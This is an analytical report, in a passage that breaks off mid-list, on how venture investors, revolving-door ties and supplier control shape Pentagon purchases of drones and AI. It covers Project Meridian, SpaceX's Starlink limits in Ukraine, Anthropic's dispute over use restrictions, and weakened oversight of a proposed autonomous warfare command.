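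A simple example shows how strong the pressure is. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups and hopes to triple its $100 million. If seven fail and two only return the money invested, the last one has to return $280 million to the fund. If the fund owns a tenth of that company, the company must eventually be worth $2.8 billion. At a valuation of five times annual revenue, it needs sales of $560 million a year.

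Small contracts can't provide that. In roughly its first three years, the Defense Innovation Unit awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million, an average of $3.4 million each. The startup would need about 165 contracts of that size every year.

Later investors need even larger programs. Someone who bought into Anduril at a $61 billion valuation and hopes to double the money needs it to be worth $122 billion. At the same valuation of $5 per dollar of revenue, Anduril would have to sell about $24 billion a year, equal to 45 percent of the DAWG request. It has other customers, including foreign governments, but its shareholders have a clear reason to care about the American defense budget.

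Technology executives have openly tried to shape beliefs about future wars. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published a 4,000-word manifesto called *The Defense Reformation*. It opens with a 1993 Pentagon dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, at which deputy defense secretary William Perry warned defense executives to prepare for deep cuts. Mergers over roughly two decades reduced more than 75 firms to five. Sankar argued that this consolidation had ruined American industry's ability to arm the country and that the remedy was speed and deregulation, both of which would help Palantir. Anduril published a similar 7,000-word document.

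An argument can serve its author's interests and still be right, and on the mergers even the Quincy Institute agrees with Palantir.

### Telling influence from demand

All this gives investors a motive, but the Pentagon might have bought the same weapons anyway. Answers to four questions would help to separate influence from demand:

- Did troops ask for the weapon before companies began to promote it?
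- Does it beat its rivals in open tests?
- Do companies with powerful backers win more often than unconnected companies with similar products?
- Do countries without these investors buy the same kind of weapon?

Iran designed the Shahed drone, and Russia builds thousands of its own version every month, both without Silicon Valley investors. Ukraine turned to small drones because it was short of artillery shells and soldiers. Responsible Statecraft's claim that investors' timetables alone explain the new weapons' popularity is therefore hard to believe. Investors may still influence which American company gets the order, how much it charges and how many drones the Pentagon buys.

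Open tests have produced some results that investors can't have arranged. A Ukrainian drone won the first Drone Dominance competition, and the LUCAS attack drone came from a firm with perhaps 15 employees. But such evidence may become harder to find. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons. Without independent tests, it is hard to know whether a weapon is good or just well marketed.

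The history of "other transaction" agreements shows how difficult it can be to tell whether government or industry acted first. Congress let successful prototypes go straight into production in a passage of fewer than 150 words. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, who was then buying technology for the Pentagon in Silicon Valley, noticed the passage and realized it could attract technology firms.

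The firms and their investors then pressed for more of these agreements. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, praised them to Congress in 2018 and recommended them the next year as chairman of a Pentagon advisory board. Sankar urged senators in 2023 to make the department more comfortable with them, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. That year Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Since 2016 the agreements have totaled more than $100 billion. The Pentagon started the change, but seven years of lobbying probably influenced how far it went.

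Schmidt had a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard, because he led a national commission on AI that called for more military spending on the technology while his venture firm was investing in AI startups. But another of his companies makes the Hornet, one of the more successful cheap drones in Ukraine.

Palantir's early dealings with the Army are evidence against the idea that private investment steers what the Pentagon buys. In 2016 the company had to sue the government to win an Army contract, relying on a 1990s law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own. Palantir would not have needed to sue if it had controlled its customer. The Army's old habits also steered purchases, in this case away from a newcomer. Ten years later, Palantir's Maven software is a permanent military program with long-term funding.

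### Project Meridian

Through Project Meridian, Hegseth has asked company leaders to help decide what the military needs. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich have until January 28, 2027 to identify the weapons and technologies that troops will require and propose ways to develop, test and field them, according to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026). The public will get an unclassified report, with a classified annex for officials. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is commissioning the work through an outside organization, apparently MITRE.

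Two of the three directors, Musk and Luckey, run companies that could profit from the findings. The third, Gingrich, does not run a weapons company. Demarest (2026) pointed out in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that Musk's SpaceX launches most American national security satellites and Luckey's Anduril supplies jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed fighters. SpaceX and its AI business, xAI, have also been competing in a $100 million program for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Such swarms are very close to what AUTOWARCOM would use.

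Musk was already benefiting from Pentagon business before the study began. In January 2026 Hegseth visited SpaceX's Texas base to announce that the military would put xAI's chatbot, Grok, on its networks. SpaceX had won a $739 million Space Force contract a few days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. The timing looks bad, but the military was also adopting Google's Gemini, and SpaceX wins launches partly because its rockets are cheap and reliable.

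The study will not award contracts, and Hegseth says it is "not about developing new strategies or new policies." But someone who helps define the problem can do a company more good than someone who signs a single order. The commissioning memo already lists artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy, robotics and biotechnology as the fields that matter. SpaceX and Anduril sell products in at least three of them. The Pentagon chose those fields before the directors had written anything, which suggests it already agreed with the directors. Michael had told reporters the previous December that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs."

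The watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight have sued over Meridian. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) reports their claim that it is a federal advisory committee operating in secret, without the charter or balanced membership that the law requires. The Pentagon responds that MITRE applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The case may depend on whether the panel legally belongs to MITRE or to the Pentagon, because advice from a contractor does not always fall under the advisory committee law.

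Such safeguards usually require advisers to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. Recusal works for a contract award, since Luckey could leave the room when Anduril's bid came up, but it works badly for a general study of future warfare, because he sells autonomous weapons and would have to sit out much of the discussion.

The criminal conflict-of-interest law may not help much. It covers federal employees who take part in particular matters that affect their finances. Musk was a federal employee in 2025, when he led the Department of Government Efficiency. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists dozens of questionable actions by him and people acting for him during his 130 days in that role, and acknowledges that not all of them broke the law. Warren is a Democrat and a determined opponent of Musk,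 but that acknowledgment makes her office's list more credible. If Meridian's directors are working for a contractor's project, the law may not apply to them.

The January report will be a rough test of the critics' claim. If it recommends things that neither SpaceX nor Anduril makes, such as minesweepers or a larger supply of ordinary shells, that would count against the critics. If it mostly recommends what the two companies already sell, the question will be whether independent experts would have chosen the same things. The report matters because Project Agincourt will still be designing the new command when the report comes out.

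### The revolving door

The most systematic evidence on personal ties comes from *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026), published in August 2026 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John Mecklin, the magazine's former editor-in-chief, and the designer Thomas Gaulkin mapped links between Congress's two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbying firms. They covered the committees' top staff and lawmakers who served on them between 2015 and 2025.

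The map shows that 21 former lawmakers and 10 former senior staff members went to work for military companies or lobbied for them. Several joined the newer firms. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman on the House committee, is now an executive at Palantir, and Jeff Miller, a former committee staff member, lobbies for the company. The map also includes Brose, who is now at Anduril.

Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, has the most direct conflict. He sits on a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy and plans to examine greater use of uncrewed ships. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which builds them, and he used to lobby for Andreessen Horowitz. The commission can only advise, but Saronic's rivals might reasonably wonder whether they will get an equal hearing.

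Responsible Statecraft quotes Mecklin as calling the study the most direct explanation he has seen of "why the defense budget always goes up." The study doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't link any of the 31 people to a budget decision. It also doesn't give the number of former members and staff who took other jobs, and the two committees together have more than 80 members at a time. Mecklin writes that the graphic is "anything but comprehensive," since it leaves out campaign donations and everyone who left the Pentagon. The study is good evidence that companies want people who know how Congress spends money, but weaker evidence of what those people achieve for them.

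The study also looked at lawmakers' investments. Lisa McClain, a Republican on the House committee, disclosed that her husband bought between $100,000 and $250,000 of xAI stock in December 2025. Those shares became SpaceX shares after the companies merged in February, a few months before SpaceX went public. Senator Tommy Tuberville has traded Lockheed Martin stock while serving on the Senate committee. Seven members of the committees broke the law on disclosing trades in 2026, mostly by reporting them late. A lawmaker with Lockheed shares and one with SpaceX shares might want different weapons, though both would gain from a bigger budget.

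Annual spending on defense lobbying by the Bulletin's nine AI companies rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees raised their donations to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60 percent. This spending is very small compared with the $5.8 billion set aside for the companies' work, and companies may lobby more because they have more contracts to protect.

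Executive branch officials have closer ties to the industry. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, used to work at Anduril, and deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, is also a venture capital adviser. He has assured companies that "the Department's checkbook is open" if they move quickly.

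Others advise the Pentagon while they still have a financial stake in the military industry. About half of the 15 people on its new Defense Policy Board work in that industry, according to *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board Work in Military Industry* (Cleveland-Stout, 2026). One of them is Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns part of Anduril. Technology executives have also been joining the Army Reserve through a unit called Detachment 201. The chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta joined first, and a new group followed in June, as *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) describes.

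Officials also leave the Pentagon for technology companies. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after resigning as Army secretary (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). An official who expects such an offer has a reason to favor possible employers. But current investments are the greatest worry, because an adviser such as Andreessen can gain directly from his own advice. An official who has left Anduril and sold his shares is less of a concern, because he may bring only his knowledge of drones.

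None of this shows that the Pentagon bought a particular weapon because of a particular investor. Proving that would probably take emails, testimony or a comparison of winning and losing bids, and the records on "other transaction" agreements are too poor for such a comparison. The critics have shown that many people are in a position to influence purchases and would profit from doing so. That justifies stricter disclosure, but not calling the whole drone program a product of venture capital.

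### Older lobbies, private losses and lower prices

Supporters can reply that the older prime contractors do all of this on a larger scale. In 2023 Senator Warren's staff counted at least 700 former Pentagon and other government officials working for the 20 largest weapons contractors. A writer for Common Dreams found that 80 percent of the three- and four-star generals who had left the military over five years went to work for the arms industry in some capacity. The five largest prime contractors also spend far more on influence than the nine AI companies.

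That answers the charge that Silicon Valley corrupted an honest system, but it doesn't show that the system now makes good choices. Two rival lobbies might keep each other in check, with Lockheed Martin's allies in Congress questioning Anduril's drones and Anduril's allies questioning Lockheed's programs. They might also both get what they want. In 2026 the White House requested about $1.5 trillion, which would be enough to buy many fighters and drones. If the $350 billion package failed, the Pentagon would have to choose between them, and lobbying would matter more.

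Supporters can also cite Brose's point that investors bear the loss when a product fails. Many investors may soon face such losses. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril and a partner at Founders Fund, predicted in June 2026 that defense technology was headed for a shakeout, according to Fortune.

But this reply covers only companies that fail before the Pentagon buys much from them. If the Pentagon orders a million drones it doesn't need, the investors profit and taxpayers bear the loss. Roberto González, the anthropologist who compares the boom to the Gold Rush, told the Bulletin that many startups will fail, but that the pot of money can keep growing as long as taxpayers can be persuaded to fill it.

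Supporters also expect competition to bring prices down. Their best example is SpaceX, which lowered the price of rocket launches. Some cheap drones, including the Hornet, have also been bargains. But there is no good evidence yet on prices across the field, because the Pentagon has received too few weapons from the new firms.

The way venture funds make money gives some reason to doubt that prices would stay low. A fund that has lost its money on seven companies out of ten needs a survivor to dominate its market, and a dominant supplier can raise its prices. If many drone companies fail, only a few sellers could remain, as happened with the mergers after the Last Supper, especially if the primes buy the failing companies.

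Naked Capitalism's *Unicorns versus Dinosaurs* argues that the newcomers will not change the system much. Stealth technology was revolutionary, but the old contractors absorbed it and built the B-2 bomber and F-35 fighter with the usual delays and overruns. The essay argues that successful startups hire former officials, set up lobbying offices and protect their existing programs, until they behave like the companies they meant to replace. It offers no data, but the lobbying figures and Palantir's recruits from Congress fit its prediction. If this argument is right, the neo-primes are both less dangerous than Sharon Weinberger fears and less useful than Brose promises.

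### Silicon Valley's dependence on the Pentagon

In a review of Weinberger's book for the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti worries about influence in the opposite direction. He argues that military money is changing what technology companies make for everyone else. Weinberger describes influence in both directions, but Petti stresses what consumers may lose.

His best example comes from Clayton Williams, a venture capitalist whom Weinberger interviewed. Williams says that five years ago, every drone company he had invested in wanted to make deliveries for Walmart. Now they are "military-first" and get 90 percent of their revenue from the armed forces. Luckey, who made virtual reality headsets for video games before founding Anduril, predicts that soldiers will have augmented reality glasses before consumers do.

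One investor's portfolio is a small sample. Delivery drone companies also faced problems such as strict flight rules and cheap Chinese competitors, so the Pentagon may have kept some of them in business rather than drawn them away from civilian work. But the $54 billion request would strengthen the incentive to switch to military work. Engineers who spend their time improving attack drones can't spend it improving ambulance drones, and no lobby represents the people who might have used those.

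Military money built much of Silicon Valley. Its early semiconductor makers sold largely to the armed forces, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for work that led to the internet. Civilians benefited greatly from both. They could also benefit from military spending on batteries and navigation software, but are less likely to benefit from spending on warheads.

Dependence also weakens the companies' ability to refuse the Pentagon. Google could afford to leave Project Maven, but a drone maker that gets nine-tenths of its revenue from the military can't credibly threaten to stop working for it. That ought to reassure officials who worry about suppliers dictating terms. But such a company also can't survive a large cut in the drone budget, so it has a strong reason to spend money in Washington to prevent one.

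## Who has the final say: companies, the Pentagon or Congress

Even a company that depends on Pentagon money may keep some control over the weapons it sells, because those weapons can need its software, data and repairs for years after delivery. In 2026 the Pentagon had disputes over this kind of control with two suppliers, SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic, and treated them very differently.

### How a supplier keeps control after the sale

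A supplier can keep control in five main ways:

- **Owning the software and technical data.** The military owns the drone, but the company keeps the source code and the engineering drawings, so nobody else can change the software or make the parts.
- **Selling a service.** The military pays for a satellite connection, for example, and never owns the satellites. The company can limit the connection or end it.
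- **Updating remotely.** New software can change what a machine does long after delivery.
- **Setting terms of use.** The license can forbid certain uses.
- **Having no rival.** A buyer with nowhere else to go has to put up with all of the above.

Ownership usually depends on who paid for development. The Pentagon's standard contracting rules give it three levels of rights to technical data:

| Who paid for development | What the Pentagon may do with the data |
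|---|---|
| The government | Use, change and share it for any purpose |
| Both | Share it with other contractors for government work, normally for five years, and then for any purpose |
| The company | Use it internally, but usually not pass it to a rival to make the product |

When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally gets the same license as other customers. Rules like this create a hidden drawback in Christian Brose's plan for companies to develop weapons with private money. Investors bear the loss if a drone fails, but if it succeeds, the company owns the design, and the Pentagon can't simply ask a competitor to improve it or build it more cheaply. The Pentagon and the company can agree on other terms, especially under "other transaction" agreements. The Pentagon has the most bargaining power while several companies are still competing for the order.

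The license matters more when the military relies more on software to fight. A company that owns targeting programs, which CSIS wants the rules to treat as weapons, has some control over the decision to attack, as well as the right to make spare parts.

Older weapons don't always belong fully to the government either. Sharon Weinberger's contrast between the new firms and the old ones holds for Lockheed Martin's F-22, but less well for the company's newer F-35 fighter. Taxpayers paid for most of the F-35's development, yet the Pentagon failed to secure much of the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called that "acquisition malpractice" in 2023. Lockheed's control of the data makes repairs slower and more expensive, but it doesn't let the company forbid a mission. A company that supplies a satellite link or an AI model may be able to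 forbid one.

### SpaceX and Ukraine's drones

SpaceX has supplied Ukraine with Starlink, its commercial satellite internet service, since the first days of Russia's 2022 invasion. That year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to the Crimean port of Sevastopol for an attack by sea drones. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The decision was his to make because no Pentagon contract covered the service at the time.

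Responsibility is harder to trace now that the US government is an intermediary between SpaceX and Ukraine. Ukrainian forces also use Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX built for the government. Ukraine gets it through a contract with the US that expires in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

Ukraine mounts Starshield terminals on the interceptor drones it sends after Russia's jet-powered Shaheds. If a terminal loses its link above 161 kilometers an hour, the interceptor becomes useless, because some of the Shaheds can fly at nearly four times that speed. A speed limit in the network is therefore enough to disable the interceptor without anyone touching it.

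SpaceX imposed limits on Starlink in Ukraine without warning on October 13, 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) collected the first reactions. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the restriction an American decision and "a big mistake." Ukraine's defense ministry announced on October 15 that the system was working again, but problems continued, and Zelensky did not report a full return to earlier speeds until October 24.

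News reports soon gave two incompatible accounts of who ordered the restrictions on Ukraine's satellite access. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, by Banco and Slattery (2026) of Reuters, traced the order to unnamed people around the president. One senior official told Reuters it had not come from Trump himself, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk was responsible, as summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk ordered the Starlink restrictions that disabled Ukrainian drones*. The sources in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also blamed Musk.

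| Account of the October limits on Starshield | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| The US military, and ultimately the president, decides on any limit | Musk |
| The administration had nothing to do with it | A White House official, anonymously |
| The order came from inside the White House | Reuters' sources |
| Musk acted without an order from Trump | US officials, to the Wall Street Journal |
| Musk spoke to senior officials, including Trump, before setting the limit | Another Wall Street Journal source |

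On October 24, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the civilian Starlink service because Ukraine was using it for offensive drone strikes, which Starlink's terms of service forbid (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine*, 2026). He still maintained that the government controlled any changes to Starshield. Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms (Associated Press, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*, 2026).

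The civilian limit was SpaceX's decision, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The company probably made the technical change to Starshield as well, but it isn't clear who requested or approved it. The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem, since a White House aide could have made a request that Musk was glad to carry out. Days before the restrictions, Trump had attacked Zelensky for striking Russian diesel refineries, and Musk had posted that "Zelensky has gone too far." These remarks show that both men were annoyed with Ukraine, but not that they planned anything together. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any deliberate political directive to harm Ukraine.

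The problem came back in November. Zelensky told European leaders about new limits on Starshield access (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*). A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of a new speed cap. SpaceX answered, "There has been no change," and the Pentagon gave no explanation (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Senior Ukrainian officials suspected that the cap was meant to pressure them during peace talks.

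If Musk acted alone, one executive weakened an ally's air defenses, which is what Weinberger fears. If a White House official gave the order, the government used a private company to punish an ally without having to admit it. Critics of the technology firms tend to stress the first possibility, but the second should worry them too, because the company would be helping officials avoid responsibility.

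Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. One of them, the Republican Thom Tillis, said the disruptions were at best an unacceptable error and at worst a deliberate decision to clear the way for a Russian attack. The inspector general, Platte Moring, first suggested putting the senators' questions to the Pentagon's policy chief. The policy office replied that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, which oversee the military's Starlink contract. Moring then declined to investigate, though his office said it might reconsider if new information emerged (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026).

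American forces are in a stronger position than Ukraine's because they deal with SpaceX directly and the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. But the government would struggle to replace SpaceX. During a quarrel with Trump in June 2025, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that carries American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The advocacy site YAC News, in *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026), adds that the Pentagon's wartime reserve does not cover communications. AUTOWARCOM would have the same problem on a larger scale if thousands of its drones relied on one company's satellites.

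### Anthropic's refusal and its punishment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its dispute with the department began over what the military could do with the models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

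Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them without human involvement and offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve it. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in unlawful surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on the military.

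The Pentagon's reply has some force, since voters did not elect Amodei and can't remove him. But limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses of AI restricts it less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban them, and the defense secretary can rewrite it. The law also allows some kinds of surveillance that Congress never considered. For example, officials can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic was asking for protection in areas where Congress had set few firm rules.

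Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models or to label the company a supply-chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the military needed the models and the second implied that using them was unsafe. He chose the label, which designates a supplier as a danger to national security and restricts the use of its products in government work. Officials usually mean foreign suppliers when they discuss such risks.

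Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws, and two courts reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Wright called the appeals ruling a major victory for the government in a dispute the courts had yet to settle.

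Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, so Anthropic appears to have started December with a win against one designation and the other still in force.

Weinberger can cite the case as an example of a private company trying to dictate terms to the Pentagon. But the government refused Anthropic's terms, and the company lost business and had to go to court. People who worry more about the Pentagon than about its suppliers are alarmed by the punishment. Other AI companies now know that openly refusing the military can lead to punishment, so they have a reason to accept whatever it asks.

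The appeals court's reasoning could apply to many other companies. SpaceX can limit a satellite link, and any firm that sends software updates to a drone can change how it behaves. If a supplier's ability to influence its product is a security risk, much of the equipment that AUTOWARCOM plans to buy carries that risk. Yet the government punished Anthropic, which had stated its limits openly, while Musk kept his role in Project Meridian after SpaceX's restrictions disrupted Ukraine's defenses.

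There are some reasons for treating the two companies differently. SpaceX's restrictions hurt a foreign army, and the company may have been following orders. OpenAI, Google and xAI sell models comparable to Anthropic's, so the government had alternatives, but nobody else has a satellite network as large as Starlink. A company's freedom to refuse the Pentagon may therefore depend less on the law than on how hard the company is to replace. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by keeping at least two suppliers for every important service and by paying for the right to run the software itself.

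### Which parts of the command need a law

Congress could settle many of these questions for AUTOWARCOM before the command buys anything. Vincent reports that a new unified command must be authorized by law, and Weeks writes that the Pentagon needs congressional approval.

The legal position is probably looser than that for the headquarters itself. Title 10 of the US Code, the body of law on the armed forces, allows the president to establish a combatant command and tell Congress afterward. Trump used this power in December 2018 to order the creation of Space Command. Three other things are harder to do without Congress:

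- **The commander.** The Senate has to confirm officers for four-star posts.
- **The money.** Only Congress can appropriate it, and the $350 billion package that would have supplied most of it has stalled.
- **Independent buying power.** Special Operations Command can buy its own equipment because Congress gave it that authority by law after the reforms of 1986.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill, described in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026), could provide the legal basis. Without legislation, Hegseth plans to delegate powers that the department already has. That could give AUTOWARCOM considerable authority. He might, for instance, let it sign "other transaction" agreements through the Defense Innovation Unit's contracting staff. But he can't delegate a power that Congress has never given him, and his successor could reverse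 any arrangement that rests only on a memo.

Congress has been more cautious with other commands. When it first allowed Cyber Command to buy its own equipment, in the defense policy act for 2016, it capped purchases at $75 million a year and set an expiration date for the authority. The $54 billion request for the DAWG is 720 times that limit. Lawmakers could start AUTOWARCOM with a similar cap and raise it as the command showed that it could buy well. But a small cap would leave the command dependent on the services that supporters want it to bypass.

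### Who would buy and who would check

In a normal weapons program, several organizations can say no. A combatant command says what it needs, a service buys it, testers outside the program check whether it works, and Congress pays for each stage. AUTOWARCOM would do several of these jobs itself, and Hegseth suggested that troops would test weapons on the battlefield wherever feasible, Turse reported.

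Its organizers also want to push purchasing decisions and money directly to frontline troops. Owen West and Max Strasiser described such a system in their October letter, according to Newsroom America. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision."

Soldiers often know better than headquarters what they need. Jakub Jajcay, for example, would have spent less on his Ukrainian team's drones and more on mortars. But a frontline unit can't easily judge whether a price is fair, or whether the license lets the manufacturer change the software later. If each unit buys whatever works for it that month, the military could also end up with many kinds of drone that can't share information. Someone above them still has to negotiate data rights and set common standards.

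Turse makes the harshest criticism of these powers in The Intercept, where he calls them "specifically designed to thwart effective oversight." A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, made a narrower complaint about money, telling The Intercept to "expect a fiasco financially." Another former official expected resistance and inertia inside the department to hinder Hegseth. Gabe Murphy, a policy analyst at the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, argued that the command, by Hegseth's own admission, is meant to cut out oversight, and that autonomous systems badly need that oversight.

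Murphy overstates what Hegseth admitted. Hegseth has said openly that he will accept more risk to speed up purchasing, which is different from wanting nobody to check. In practice, though, the two can be hard to separate. A review takes time partly because someone outside the program has to read the data and ask questions. An officer under orders to deliver quickly would be tempted to skip the review, particularly if the same headquarters had chosen the weapon and needed it to succeed.

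The Pentagon responds that slow rules also get people killed. "The pace of war is changing faster than the processes to support it," Hegseth said at Quantico. He had made the same case in a memo from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. He wrote that America's adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale."

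Ukraine's experience supports him on cheap drones. The long-range FP-1 lost most of its effectiveness within two years, so a two-year trial could have ended with the approval of a weapon that no longer worked well. His argument is much weaker for software that picks targets. A faulty $500 drone usually wastes $500, but a fault in a program that directs a thousand drones could send all of them to the wrong place. A bad decision about who owns the data could also bind the Pentagon for as long as it uses the weapon.

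### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon has already weakened one of its main independent checks, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The office assesses whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. A large program normally needs the office's assessment before full production.

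In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by law, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $54 billion request for the DAWG. Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

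The cuts may affect the testing of AUTOWARCOM's cheap drones less than critics fear. The office concentrates on large programs, and many cheap drones would be too small to get its attention even if it were fully staffed. Field reports from soldiers may be a better test of those drones anyway. But software that coordinates many kinds of weapon would need testers who understand AI, have access to the code and do not work for the buyer or the manufacturer, and an office of 46 people would have few of them available.

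Company ownership can also hinder testing. If the company keeps the source code and training data, testers can watch what a weapon does in a trial but may not be able to find out why, or predict what it will do elsewhere. Each software update could then make the last test obsolete. Congress could make independent testers' access to the code and data a condition of the command's buying powers, even where the company keeps ownership.

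### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and their clearest plan so far concerns SpaceX. In November, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote to Elon Musk, telling him to keep all communications since September 1 about Ukraine's Starlink and Starshield service, including any between SpaceX, the White House and the Pentagon. They gave him until November 30 to confirm he had. YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026) describes the letter as preparation for investigations Democrats intend to open in the new year. Coons is expected to chair the Foreign Relations Committee.

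The senators wrote that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 strikes on Ukraine during the October disruption. They didn't show how many of those strikes the interceptors would otherwise have stopped. They worried more broadly that the same weakness might "persist" in systems the US government relies on.

The letter did not require Musk to hand over anything. But once Democrats lead the committees, they can issue subpoenas that could establish who ordered the limits. Emails might show that Musk or White House officials misled the public about Starshield.

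The change of control will also affect the command directly, because a Democratic Senate would vote on its commander. The Pentagon is due to send Trump its choice by January 7, four days after the new Congress convenes. Senators often use confirmation hearings to get promises, and they could ask this nominee to accept independent testing or to publish the command's "other transaction" agreements. Such a promise would not be legally binding, but a commander who broke it would have to face the same committee at budget time.

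Some Democrats also want to write limits like Anthropic's into law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorization and for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a law would address the Pentagon's complaint about companies making the rules, because elected lawmakers would make them. Trump could veto a separate bill. Supporters would have a better chance of passing the limits as part of the annual defense policy bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject and which the Pentagon may need for its new command.

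## Whether expendable machines make war easier to start

Congress will vote on the command's budget and its commander, but legislators have little reason to resist a war that voters ignore. Critics fear that voters will ignore more wars once most of the losses are machines. Political scientists have been testing whether this is true for over a decade, mostly by studying remotely piloted drones.

### The moral hazard argument

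*Moral hazard* began as an insurance term. A driver with full coverage may park less carefully, because the insurer pays if someone steals the car. A leader who attacks with machines is in a similar position, except that people on the other side still die.

Major Bradley Craycraft, an Army strategist, opened his July 2026 Small Wars Journal essay with Agincourt, two months before Hegseth named his project after the battle. Craycraft draws the same military lesson from it as Hegseth and calls the shift to cheap weapons "a brutal operational necessity," but he worries about the political effects. He argues that kings who needed ordinary men to fight had to offer them rights and a share in the nation, and that public grief and debate then became a restraint on war. Craycraft thinks the volunteer army and long-range strikes had already weakened that restraint, although they still put some pilots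 and troops at risk.

His history is oversimplified. Mass citizen armies fought both world wars, so needing public consent has not reliably kept governments out of large wars. The essay also has no data on whether leaders with drones fight more often.

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) uses bargaining theory to explain the worry. Suppose two countries quarrel over something worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The first country has a 60 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 50 to it and it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. The second has a 40 percent chance, so war is worth 30 to it and it will concede up to 70. Both countries therefore do better than they would expect to by fighting if they agree on a settlement that gives the first between 50 and 70.

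If drones cut the first country's cost to 2, it will demand at least 58. The two can still settle, but a smaller misjudgment can now prevent a deal. If the second country is overconfident and thinks the first would win only 45 percent of the time, it will concede no more than 55. The two could have settled between 50 and 55 at the old cost, but with the drones there is no deal that both would accept.

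For machines to cause more wars in practice, four things have to be true:

- Fear of losing their own soldiers must be holding leaders back now.
- Machines must take soldiers' places instead of fighting alongside them.
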